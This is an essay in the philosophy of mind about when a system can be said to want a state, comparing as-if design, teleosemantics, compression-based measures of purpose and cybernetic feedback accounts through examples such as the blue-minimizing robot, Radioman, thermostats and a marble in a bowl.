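# When a system wants something: as-if design, teleosemantics and the attribution of goals

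## Wanting a state and being moved by a signal

People say that a bacterium wants sugar, that a chess program wants to win and that a thermostat wants the room at twenty degrees. To want a state of affairs, in this sense, is to have it as a goal, which does not imply consciousness or feeling. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about what makes such statements true, when they are true. Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same question, because training produces systems whose goals, if they have any, nobody wrote down.

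There are several competing accounts of what it means for a system to want a state. According to one, a system wants a state when it seems designed to achieve that state, whether or not anybody designed the system. Another depends on whether the system still reaches the state when something gets in its way. Teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, derives what an internal state is about from the function of that state, or of the mechanisms that produce and use it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has goals if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with those goals. All of these accounts face the difficulty that inside the system there is only a signal, such as a sensor reading, a neuron's firing or a number in memory. The signal causes the behaviour, and would do so even if the state the system supposedly wants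 were nowhere near.

### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's much-discussed *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera across the scene and averages the red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the part of the scene that registered blue, and continues. The program does nothing else, but anyone who watched the robot at work among blue objects would call it a blue-minimizer, a machine that exists to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

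Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and does the same on every later visit. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot never fires at it because it is grey. Next he fits a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to stop him, and afterwards it starts shooting at yellow things without correcting for the lens. Finally, Alexander gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how holograms work. The robot's behaviour stays the same because the code that fires the laser takes no instructions from the module.

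Alexander concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer" because it carries out a routine without trying to increase or decrease any quantity. One could still call it a minimizer by adding exceptions (it minimizes whatever looks blue to its present camera, holograms aside), but he compares this to overfitting a curve. Any goal belonged to the robot's makers. In his story, the Department of Homeland Security may have built the robot to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, but that purpose was lost when the department turned it into code.

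One commenter objected that saying "this is the program it runs, therefore it has no goal" is like saying "it is made of atoms, therefore it has no goal". On this view, a program can explain a goal without ruling it out. Alexander answered that the goal and the program lead to different predictions. A robot with the goal of killing terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to make it build cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-shooting robot lets anyone reprogram it. He conceded that the robot has goals on a looser definition, but not goals that stay the same across contexts or that it can reflect on.

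Requiring a system to resist being rewritten before we say it wants something seems too strict. A hungry dog still wants its dinner, even though it does nothing to stop a vet from giving it a drug that will kill its appetite. The hologram is better evidence because the blue-minimizing description makes a definite prediction there, at least for the version of the robot that understands projectors, and that prediction is wrong.

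Giving the robot an explicit goal would not remove every difficulty. Wei Dai, another commenter, imagined a robot that behaves the same way but chooses its actions by their expected results. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and ranks outcomes lower the more blue cells they contain. The actual world is not a flat grid, so one can still ask what state of it the robot wants.

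### The same doubt about people

Human senses raise a similar problem. Daylight can be hundreds of times brighter than the light in a room, yet a friend's blue jeans look much the same outdoors as indoors. The cells of the retina adapt to the average light around them and pass on mostly departures from that average. Hearing, touch and taste adapt too. Much of the information about a stimulus's absolute intensity is therefore lost in the sense organ. Suppose a shock of 140 volts would cure someone's neurological disorder. If the nerves pass on only how strong the shock is relative to a shifting baseline, the mechanism that attaches value to their signals cannot attach value to 140 volts as such.

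Choices also depend on baselines. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72 per cent chose the programme with a certain outcome when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 per cent chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. If both a brain's inputs and its choices depend so heavily on a point of reference, it is unclear in what sense the brain wants an objective state of affairs.

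People care about many things they do not sense. Someone can care very much whether they have $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, although no nerve connects them to the bank's computers. They infer the balance from a statement or a screen, and they care about the balance. So people can want things that their sense organs do not measure. The facts about adaptation constrain only theories of one mechanism, the one that values stimuli as they come in. But the bank example assumes that something in the brain is about the balance rather than the digits on the screen, and this still needs to be explained.

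### The argument in steps

Behind both the robot and the brain lies an argument that one can set out as follows.

1. An internal signal fully explains the behaviour.
2. The signal is not the goal state.
3. So the goal state does no work in explaining the behaviour.

To conclude from this that the system does not want the goal state, we also have to assume that a system wants a state only if that state helps explain what the system does.

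As it stands, the argument would also show that nobody ever wants a drink, since signals in nerves and muscles explain the movement of an arm towards a glass of water. This is the commenter's point about atoms. Alexander's hologram is a different and more modest argument, since it counts against attributing the goal to the robot but allows that other systems might pass the same test.

The rival accounts reject different steps of the argument. Some people hold that a system wants the signal itself, so an animal wants the neural state that food produces and a trained network wants its reward (the number that the training procedure uses to change its behaviour). They deny that signal and goal state are distinct. Defenders of as-if design and of steering tests deny that the signal explains everything. A blue reading explains why the laser fired at noon, but not why a camera, a threshold and a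 laser fit together in a way that removes blue objects. In a more capable system, no single reading would explain why the system takes another route to the same place when the usual one is blocked.

On the teleosemantic view, a goal state can help explain a frog's behaviour even if the signal is the whole cause of what the frog does at a given moment. Frogs whose signals led them to food left descendants, so past meals help explain why today's frogs have the signal. Dennett argues that explanations by signal and by goal do not compete, because someone who knew the physical cause of every movement could still miss a pattern that shows up only in terms of goals. Those who try to measure goal-directedness treat it as a matter of degree, which depends on how much mentioning the goal improves predictions of the behaviour.

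### Aboutness, error and direction of fit

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, which has no special connection with intending to do things. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives deliberately varied examples: a belief about the weather in South Bend, the lines on a map of its streets, and the needle of a car's gas gauge. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, counted desire as a case because in desire something is desired.

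Brentano also noticed that a mental state can be directed at something that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example that Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but one can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. People mostly want things that have not happened yet, and some of those things never will. A wanted state that never comes about cannot cause anything, so if it helps explain behaviour, it does not do so as an ordinary cause. A theory of wanting has to show how a state inside a system can be directed at something absent.

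If a state can be about something, it can also be wrong about it. A frog will snap at a small pellet moved past it. If the frog's visual signal is about food, it misrepresents the pellet as food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* treats the difference between correct and incorrect representation as arguably central to the subject. If a signal were about whatever set it off, it would be about flies when flies set it off and about pellets when pellets did, and it could never be wrong. Alexander's lens raises the same issue. Nothing in the program settles whether the camera reading misrepresents a yellow wall as blue or correctly registers light that excites the blue channel.

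Desires do not go wrong in this way. If someone wants tea and has none, the desire is unfulfilled but not mistaken. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like a statement, has to match the world, whereas the world has to change to match a desire, as with a command. Taken literally, direction of fit might concern what ought to match what, or what tends to cause what, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports little sign of a consensus. The distinction is hard to draw in simple systems. The robot's blue reading rises when blue light arrives, as a belief about blue should, but it also starts the laser, as a desire might.

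The last distinction is between derived and original intentionality, or aboutness. A gas gauge is about gasoline because people built it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived, meaning it comes from some other intentional state. Speaks defines intentionality as original if it can't be explained by other intentional phenomena. Many philosophers think only minds have original intentionality, though Dennett denies that even minds do. When Alexander attributes the robot's goal to its makers, he is in effect calling it derived. A bacterium has no makers, so if it wants sugar, the want is its own.

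### Desire as a disposition to act

Many philosophers would start from a simpler idea, that an organism desires p if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the simplest form of the most widely held theory of desire. An organism can have such a disposition without acting on it, as when someone craves a mango but stays at home because the shop is far away.

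This counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she has no desire to. The usual repair adds belief, so that to desire p is to be disposed to do the things that, as far as the organism can tell, will probably lead to p. The repair also separates Alexander's robot from a creature with goals. The simple theory implies that the robot wants less blue when it is among ordinary blue objects. The repaired theory implies that it doesn't, because the side module can know that the projector is the thing to destroy while the laser keeps firing at the hologram.

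Warren Quinn's Radioman, from 1993, is a harder case. Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not do this to hear music, news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in it. Many philosophers have since used the case to show that a disposition to act is not enough for desire. Quinn himself claimed only that the state gives him no reason to turn on radios, and wrote that he was "not at all sure" whether it is a desire.

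Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, go further and argue that Radioman has no such desire. They specify that he acts on his beliefs and not by mere reflex. He enters a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stays out if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. They argue that a basic desire, one that rests on no other belief or desire, must give its owner a reason to act without further support, and that only feelings of attraction and aversion, or dispositions to have them, can do that. Radioman has neither the feelings nor the dispositions.

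Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, takes the other side. He thinks the case feels strange only because Radioman acts for no further end, and people do that all the time, as when someone follows the flight of a bird for its own sake. He offers a variant in which a demon gives a man a disposition to be in noisy places. When the man is in a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the windows to the traffic or starts to sing. Few would hesitate to say that he wants noise. If Radioman protests that he detests turning on radios, Pineda-Oliva compares him to an addict who detests the drug he takes, and who both wants it and wants not to want it.

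The noisy variant is persuasive, but it changes Quinn's case more than it seems to. The noise-lover has many ways to reach one result, while Quinn's original, as far as Quinn describes him, responds to one kind of cue with one kind of act. Pineda-Oliva himself separates desires from habits on this ground, since a habit is a fixed response to a particular stimulus. So Radioman's case depends on details Quinn left out. He is not far from the robot if he reacts only to radios he happens to see, but it is hard to deny that he has a goal if he goes looking for them, as he does in Smithies and Weiss's telling.

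The remaining dispute is largely about the word "desire". Smithies and Weiss accept a broader class of motivational states, which combine with representations to produce behaviour and which unconscious creatures may have. They object only to calling these states "desires". The question of whether a bacterium or a neural network has a goal is about this broader class, and Radioman is not a counterexample there.

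Others hope to keep the link between desire and action without defining desire by it. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) describes Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that to desire something is for one's reward-learning system to treat it as a reward. Pober defends a version based on the reward the system expects. On this kind of theory, a bare disposition to turn on radios is not a desire. But Pober grants that one can fairly worry about a modified Radioman, who is the same except that his reward system responds when he turns on a radio.

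A deeper problem with the belief-based theory is that it explains what a desire is about in terms of the organism's beliefs, which are themselves about things. Pineda-Oliva replaces beliefs with perceptions so that the theory covers dogs, but perceptions are about things too, so the problem remains. We can use the theory to identify which of a creature's states are desires once we know what its other states represent, but it cannot explain how a physical signal came to represent anything in the first place.

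The theory also still counts too many states as desires. In Dennis Stampe's example, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief makes him nervous, which disposes him to serve in just that way and double fault, though he badly wants not to. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem with a version of the theory in which a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it. The player's belief causes the double fault, but that is not the belief's function. This leaves open what determines a state's function in a creature that had no designer.

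## The as-if design criterion

One proposal holds that a system wants a state when it is as though designed to achieve that state, whether or not anyone designed it. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, its sensors, its motors and the chemistry that connects them work together as they would if an engineer had built it to reach sugar. According to the proposal, that is enough for the bacterium to want sugar. Because the proposal does not require the bacterium to have beliefs, it avoids the circularity of theories that use beliefs to explain what desires are about.

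The as-if design criterion is safest read as a proposal, since no published account seems to state it in quite these words as a theory of wanting. Several writers have come close to it, and their disagreements help clarify what it means.

### Design without a designer

The words "as though" mean that the criterion does not require a designer. Thomas Aquinas, in a passage quoted in *What actually is design?* (2011), observed that things without intelligence nearly always act in the same way, so as to get the best result. He concluded that they reach their end "designedly", and inferred that an intelligence directs them. Kant held in *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that we cannot think of living things as organized without also thinking that somebody produced them intentionally. This is a claim about human thinking, and it does not imply that somebody did produce them.

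Since Darwin, many people have said that the design in living things is real and only the designer is missing. Dennett says this in Philosophy Talk's *Intelligent Design*. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes Philip Kitcher to the same effect and contrasts him with Paul Sheldon Davies, who thinks that design requires a designer by definition. A defender of the as-if criterion doesn't have to take a side, because the criterion requires only apparent design, and Davies grants that the products of natural selection bear marks of it.

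Dennett's "design stance" leaves a similar choice open. Someone who takes this stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its design, as a traveller relies on a motel alarm clock without knowing whether a quartz crystal or a balance wheel keeps its time. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara, Borgo and Garbacz (2010) argue that the stance has two versions, one that attributes beliefs and goals to a designer and one that does not. Only the second is useful here, because the first would explain a system's goals by its designer's goals.

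Even so, the definition may be circular. To design something for a purpose is to want it to serve that purpose, so a definition of wanting that mentions design seems to rely on the idea it should explain. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski suggests a way out. He calls a thing "structurally-optimized" if the hypothesis that it scores highly on some purpose predicts many of its features, which we can check without identifying what did the optimizing.

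A thing can be as though "designed to achieve" a result that it never brings about. Bauer mentions the launching apparatus of Langley's Aerodrome, an early flying machine. Its job was to provide the initial lift, even though it failed and, given the laws of physics, could not have succeeded. Similarly, the male American alligator's water dance is for courtship even when no female responds. So the criterion allows for wants that go unfulfilled and for wanted states that never exist.

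The fit between a thing and a purpose also comes in degrees. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024), by Ramana Kumar, Steve Petersen and John Wentworth, Petersen gives the example of early wings. Before wings helped animals glide, they did something else, perhaps helping with balance or gathering seeds, and there was no precise moment when they became wings for gliding. But someone who sees such a wing will predict more by supposing the animal glides than by supposing it needs to fit into small spaces.

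Whether a system looks "as though designed" may depend partly on the person looking. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, cites many psychological studies suggesting that people see purpose where there is none, and do so from a young age. A firefly's mating display and a tadpole's metamorphosis have quite different mechanisms. He suggests that perhaps all they share is that both remind us of what we would see if a system were consciously aiming at something or if an agent had designed it. If that is all "as though" means, the criterion describes how we react to a system rather than a property of the system itself.

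### Purpose as a shorter description

In the dialogue, Wentworth looks for a feature of the thing itself that would justify the impression. He starts with a jigsaw puzzle. He guesses that many kinds of alien mind would conclude that the pieces are supposed to fit together, and he asks what pattern in the pieces the aliens would be noticing.

Petersen doubts that puzzle pieces are supposed to do anything apart from what puzzle-makers intend. He imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood from around the world that happen to form a sphere with almost no gaps, and asks whether they are supposed to fit together. Wentworth answers that the pile has that purpose, although the pieces did not have it while scattered among the world's other driftwood. Petersen then imagines that the same pieces wash ashore in a loose pile by chance, with no collector. Wentworth accepts that this pile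 has the purpose too, because he is asking about the pile and not its history. Finally, Petersen imagines the pieces spread further and further apart. Wentworth replies that a tight pile of matching pieces is many orders of magnitude more likely to come from someone who wanted them to fit than from chance, and that this advantage shrinks as the pieces spread out, until the wood looks like any other driftwood.

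He then restates the idea in terms of computer programs. One can measure how much pattern some data contain by the length of the shortest program that generates them. Sometimes the shortest program has this form:

argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

"Argmax" means the option that maximizes some quantity, so the program finds whatever scores highest on the objective within the constraints. If a program of this form can generate the data in far fewer bits than programs of other forms, the data are well modelled as optimized for that objective. The formula avoids circularity because it refers to neither a designer nor a desire.

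Wentworth's example of a real system is a neural network trained to play Go. Instead of sending the long list of numbers that make up the network, its weights, one could send the number of layers, the number of nodes in each and the quantity that training minimized. According to Petersen, this would take the receiver most of the way to recovering the weights. The rest would still look random, because training starts from random numbers, which no program can shorten. Wentworth thinks it very likely that this is the best compression, but there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that generates a given set of data.

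He adds that real things are seldom fully optimized. A heart, for example, is a good pump but not the best possible one. It may therefore be better to replace the argmax with an instruction to pick one of the high-scoring options.

### A device with thirty switches

Suppose a device has 30 switches, each on or off. If their positions are random, describing them takes 30 bits, one for each switch. Now suppose that for any given goal, such as keeping a tank of water warm, each switch has a better position, and the person receiving the description can work out which it is. We can then describe the positions by naming the goal and listing the switches that are in the wrong position for it.

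If the goal is one of 4,096 equally likely candidates, naming it takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. Stating the number of exceptions, which lies between 0 and 30, takes about 5 bits. If there are k exceptions, identifying them takes log₂ C(30,k) bits, where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k switches out of 30.

| Exceptions | Bits to say which | Total bits | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
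| 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 25.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 28.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 31.7 | −1.7 |

With no exceptions, naming the goal saves 13 bits. Each bit saved corresponds to a factor of two in probability, so such a device is evidence for the goal over chance by a factor of about 8,000. With four exceptions, naming the goal makes the description longer, even though 26 of the 30 switches are still set as the goal requires. This is because there are 4,096 goals to choose from. If their ideal settings are unrelated, about one random device in nine will match some goal at least that well.

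The table quantifies Scott Alexander's complaint about overfitting the blue-shooting robot, because each further exception reduces the saving from attributing a goal to the robot.

The goal must do better than chance, and also better than any description that doesn't mention goals. If all 30 switches were on, "all on" would describe them in fewer bits than any goal would. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Measuring Optimization Power* that if a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without saying that it wants to. He had already proposed treating a system as having preferences only if stating them shortens our total description of what happens and no better description lets us avoid talking about goals. Alexander's robot fails this test because its routine takes a few lines to write down, and those lines predict everything it does, including its shots at the hologram.

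### Rocks and the laws of physics

A rock also has a short description, as Petersen points out. It is cohesive in a way that distinguishes it from its surroundings, and someone who knew the initial conditions and physical laws that produced it could compress the description much further. Nobody thinks that rocks have purposes, but they would seem to have them if compressibility were the mark of a purpose.

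Wentworth replies that an objective should be judged by how much it adds to what one already knows. He notes that physics can be written as an argmax, since physicists can derive how bodies move from the principle that a quantity called action is, roughly, as small as possible. If any argmax were enough, everything in the universe would have a goal. He therefore takes physics as given and asks whether adding an objective shortens the description further. It does for the driftwood sphere but not for an ordinary rock, because the only goal that would predict the rock's exact shape is the goal of having that shape, and stating that goal takes as many bits as describing the rock.

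The same reply deals with a difficulty that Bauer raises for realists about purpose. Whenever the way a process starts determines how it ends, we can say that it started that way in order to end that way. For example, we could say that the Moon's gravity has the purpose of making tides. But anyone who knows about the Moon's gravity can already predict the tides, and adding a purpose doesn't make the prediction any easier.

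However, the reply applies even to people if the observer is powerful enough. Someone who could calculate the motion of every particle would gain nothing by describing a person in terms of goals. Petersen accepts this and says that goals are useful to ordinary humans. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts in a machine. Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, finds such definitions unsatisfactory because they stop working once we have an algorithm's source code and can compute what it will do. A program that searches for the best route is still searching even if someone can predict what it will do.

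The best repair is probably to compare only programs that someone could run in practice. A simulation of every particle in a dog may be short to specify, but it would run far too slowly to predict whether the dog will go to its bowl. A drawback is that whether a thing has a purpose then depends partly on the computing power of whoever is describing it.

### What the observer already knows

The verdict also depends on the observer's knowledge. In the example of the switches, naming the goal took 12 bits because there were 4,096 candidates. An engineer who knows that devices of this kind serve one of only 64 purposes can name the goal in 6 bits. For that engineer, the device with four exceptions saves about 4 bits instead of losing 2, so the engineer should call it purposeful, while an observer who has to consider all 4,096 candidates should not.

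Wentworth agrees that people with different background knowledge could disagree about which things an objective models well. Kumar, who had worried that the account was too objective, sees this as an advantage. He says there is an objective answer to which patterns are real once we fix a starting point, such as a particular mind or culture. Petersen remarks that this is less objective than a view from nowhere, but a thing's function still isn't simply whatever somebody thinks it is.

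*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) considers a theorist who studies a robot without knowing what its builder made it for. The robot's actions may be consistent with several goals, in which case the theorist wants to find them all.

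This matters less for larger systems. Suppose the device had 300 switches and the same proportion of exceptions, 40 in all. Naming the goal would still take 12 bits but would now save about 114, so the engineer's 6-bit advantage would no longer affect the verdict. An observer who has never heard of the goal must first define it, but only once, and for a large enough system the goal saves more bits than its definition takes. Background knowledge is therefore more likely to decide the verdict for a thermostat than for a dog. Finding the right goal may still be hard in practice. One commenter on the dialogue pointed out that even a superintelligence trained only to predict molecular structures would struggle to work out what a hammer is for.

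### The hammer

A hammer is a more serious problem for the as-if design criterion, because it is as though designed to drive nails but doesn't want anything. Somebody did design it for that purpose, and from the purpose we can predict the weight of the head, the hardness of the face and the length of the handle.

Kumar and Petersen disagree about whether the hammer has its function in its own right. Kumar thinks it does, because something about that arrangement of matter makes it good for driving nails. By the same reasoning, he thinks it always had the function of a doorstop too. Petersen thinks a hammer's function depends on what people intend, so if someone started using it only as a doorstop, there would be no deep fact about whether it was still for driving nails. Nobody in this argument claims that the hammer wants to drive nails.

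Requiring a better fit between structure and purpose would not exclude artefacts that want nothing. A jet engine has thousands of parts whose shapes make sense only if we know what the engine is for, so knowing its purpose would shorten its description by far more bits than knowing a hammer's purpose would shorten the hammer's. Yet the engine does not want to push an aeroplane forward. If wanting were only a high degree of as-if design, the engine would be a better candidate for it than many simple animals.

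Putting more weight on the word "achieve" is a fair way to defend the criterion against the hammer example, but it fails for Filan's bottle cap. A hammer lying next to a nail achieves nothing, so perhaps it is as though designed to help a carpenter achieve something. A bottle cap keeps the water in all day with no help from anyone, and without it the water would probably evaporate or spill. Filan concludes that the cap is just a rigid object, designed by something else that wanted the water to stay in the bottle.

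He also considers his liver. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be. Still, it would be odd to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. Compression handles this part of the case well, because the goal of a high bank balance predicts very little about how a liver breaks down toxins, while the goal of breaking them down predicts a lot. The criterion therefore correctly identifies the liver's function, but having a function does not mean that the liver wants anything.

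Biologists and philosophers of biology make a similar distinction. Okasha writes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Parts and traits have functions, whereas goals belong to whole organisms. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, we can also say that the swallow has that goal, but we can't say that the swallow has the function its feathers have.

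A single behaviour can have one state as its goal and another as its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which one can show by moving artificial lights, and that the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright has the biology slightly wrong and that the movement more likely helps the plankton avoid predators, but he accepts that its goal and function can differ. An engineer who wanted to protect plankton from predators might well build them to follow the light, so it is unclear whether "designed to achieve" refers to constant light or to safety from predators.

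In a more extreme case, an ant infected with a parasite called the liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's climb is as though designed to get the ant eaten, but it would be strange to conclude that the ant wants to be eaten. Okasha uses the case to show that we can treat an organism as a single agent only if its traits mostly work towards the same end. The case also shows that a system's behaviour can be as though designed for a goal that belongs to something else.

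The same is true of the hammer, whose design serves the carpenter. In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) defends a theory on which something has a function exactly when it contributes to a system's goal. On this theory, the metal strip in a thermostat has the function of gauging temperature because doing so contributes to what the whole thermostat does. If Tugby is right, functions depend on goals, so we couldn't explain what it takes to have a goal with an account of function alone. But even on other theories of function, the hammer, the bottle cap and the liver have functions without wanting anything. So the as-if design criterion is a good account of having a function, but wanting requires a further condition.

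Benefit does not separate wanting from function either. Petersen says that something has a function "for itself" when performing the function benefits the system it belongs to, which is true of a heart but not of a hammer. A liver meets this condition, but it wants nothing. Wants also do not have to benefit whoever has them, since people want cigarettes and want strangers to survive earthquakes.

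A more promising idea is that the system must pursue its goal in more than one way. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs. A physiologist is unlikely to find anything that all these behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack. They belong together because they are all ways of getting food. A bottle cap has only one way of keeping water in a bottle, and its shape fully explains how it does so.

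A blender is very well designed for blending apples, but we wouldn't say that it wants to blend them. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares imagines a blender that spits out the oranges someone has put in it, crawls to the pantry, loads itself with apples and plugs itself in. He thinks we might then want to start talking as though it had goals.

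## Steering towards a state despite obstacles

Soares's blender seems to want apples because it ends up full of them even though things keep going wrong. William James made a similar point in 1890, in a passage quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet is a matter of luck, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and takes whatever path leads there.

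Perhaps a system wants a state if it keeps reaching that state when something disturbs it, or when it starts from somewhere else. A hammer fails this test. So does a bottle cap, which keeps the water in while tight but doesn't tighten itself if someone loosens it.

### Purpose controlled by feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. The result was Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

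The paper classifies behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at some final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this is vague, and rely on examples. A clock has a purpose for its maker, but its movement isn't directed at any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but someone can equally well fire it at random, so hitting a target is no part of how the gun works. By the same reasoning, a hammer's purpose belongs to the carpenter. A torpedo that homes in on ships, however, is "intrinsically purposeful".

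Unlike the gun, the torpedo has negative feedback. Its error, the difference between its present course and one that leads to the ship, controls its steering. If it is heading too far to the left, it turns right and the error shrinks. Rosenblueth and colleagues define teleological (goal-directed) behaviour as behaviour controlled in this way. The definition does not require the future to act on the present, because the present error turns the torpedo.

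Feedback can also go wrong. If a machine that follows a light overshoots badly each time it turns, its swings grow until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient surely wants the drink as much as anyone else, so a system can want a state and still steer towards it badly.

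A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for signals from the eye to correct it partway through. The paper still classes the strike as purposeful, since the frog needs a signal from the fly at some point, but not necessarily during the movement. A frog that misses can strike again, correcting its aim between movements.

### How a thermostat holds a temperature

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. *The Road to Wanting*, one of its online supplements, presents the household thermostat as one of the simplest things with "wantlike" behaviour. Their example keeps a house between 70 and 74°F, or roughly 21 to 23°C. In cold weather it works like this:

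1. Two thin strips of different metals, welded together, expand by different amounts as the temperature changes, so the pair bends.
2. When the room cools to 70°F, the strip has bent far enough to close a switch, and the heater comes on.
3. The heater warms the room, and the warmer air bends the strip back.
4. The switch opens and the heater goes off.
5. The house loses heat to the outdoors, the strip bends again, and the cycle repeats.

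At 74°F the strip has bent far enough the other way to start the air conditioning, without any part of the device having to store the number 70.

Suppose a house loses, each hour, a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and a running heater adds 12 degrees an hour. When it is 30°F outside, a house at 70°F loses 4 degrees an hour, so the thermostat runs the heater a third of the time. If the outdoor temperature drops to 10°F, the house loses 6 degrees an hour, so the thermostat runs the heater half the time and the house stays at about 70°F.

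Now replace the thermostat with a timer that always runs the heater for a third of the time. When it is 30°F outside, the timer works just as well. At 10°F, the house cools to 50°F, where it again loses 4 degrees an hour. An engineer might have designed the timer to keep this house warm in its usual weather, and we could work out that purpose from its settings. But the timer does the same thing whatever happens to the house. Steering requires more than as-if design, because what a steering system does depends on how far it is from the goal state.

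Steering also produces an odd statistical pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a researcher who had never heard of thermostats would find that cold weather has no visible effect on the temperature of houses but does affect how much gas they burn. The thermostat, like Romeo, reaches the same end by varying the means.

A rock rolling down a mountain follows the slope beneath it, and if it rolls into a ravine near the top, it stays there. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if an object kept changing course to avoid such ravines and got all the way to the bottom, they would start to describe it as behaving as if it wanted to be lower down.

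### The marble in the bowl

A bowl has no ravines, so a marble let go anywhere on the side ends up at the bottom. If you push it away, it comes back.

This is awkward for the philosophers who turned cybernetics into a general theory of goals. Ernest Nagel, one of the most influential, relied on the ideas of plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal along different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts to changes that would otherwise prevent the goal. Tugby sets out Nagel's more exact version, which starts with a system in a goal state G. Some changes in one of its parts would remove the system from G if every other part stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if, for some range of these changes, its parts compensate so that it stays in G or heads back to it. The wider the range, the more goal-directed the system.

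The blood of mammals is about 90 per cent water. The kidneys take water out and the muscles release water into it, and when an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in a way that restores the balance. This system is plastic and persistent, but so is a marble in a bowl, and hardly anyone thinks the marble wants to be at the bottom.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* examines the attempts to exclude such cases. On one reading, Nagel required at least two independent variables to govern the system. Bedau meets this requirement with a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. If the theory requires two independent restoring forces, he gives the pendulum a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the blood and not to each other. Nagel later said that the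 balance must depend on how the system is built, as in a steam engine, where disconnecting the governor ends its control of the speed. But smashing the bowl also stops the marble from returning. Finally, Bedau argues that complexity is not enough, since a pendulum has no goal even if its rubber band changes temperature with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge and its magnet runs on power from a distant waterfall.

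Bedau concludes that what the marble lacks is value, because its behaviour does nobody any good. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's behaviour would indeed contribute to a goal. But that would give the marble a function like a liver's, and a liver does not want anything.

The original cybernetic definition handles the marble better than Nagel's does. The marble has no sensor, and its behaviour is not active because the energy for its return comes from whoever pushed it. The as-if design criterion also excludes an ordinary marble, since gravity and the shape of the bowl predict where it will go. But as-if design, persistence and plasticity would not be enough without feedback. A weighted toy that stands up again whenever a child knocks it over is as though designed to stand upright, and it gets there from any direction, but it doesn't want to stand.

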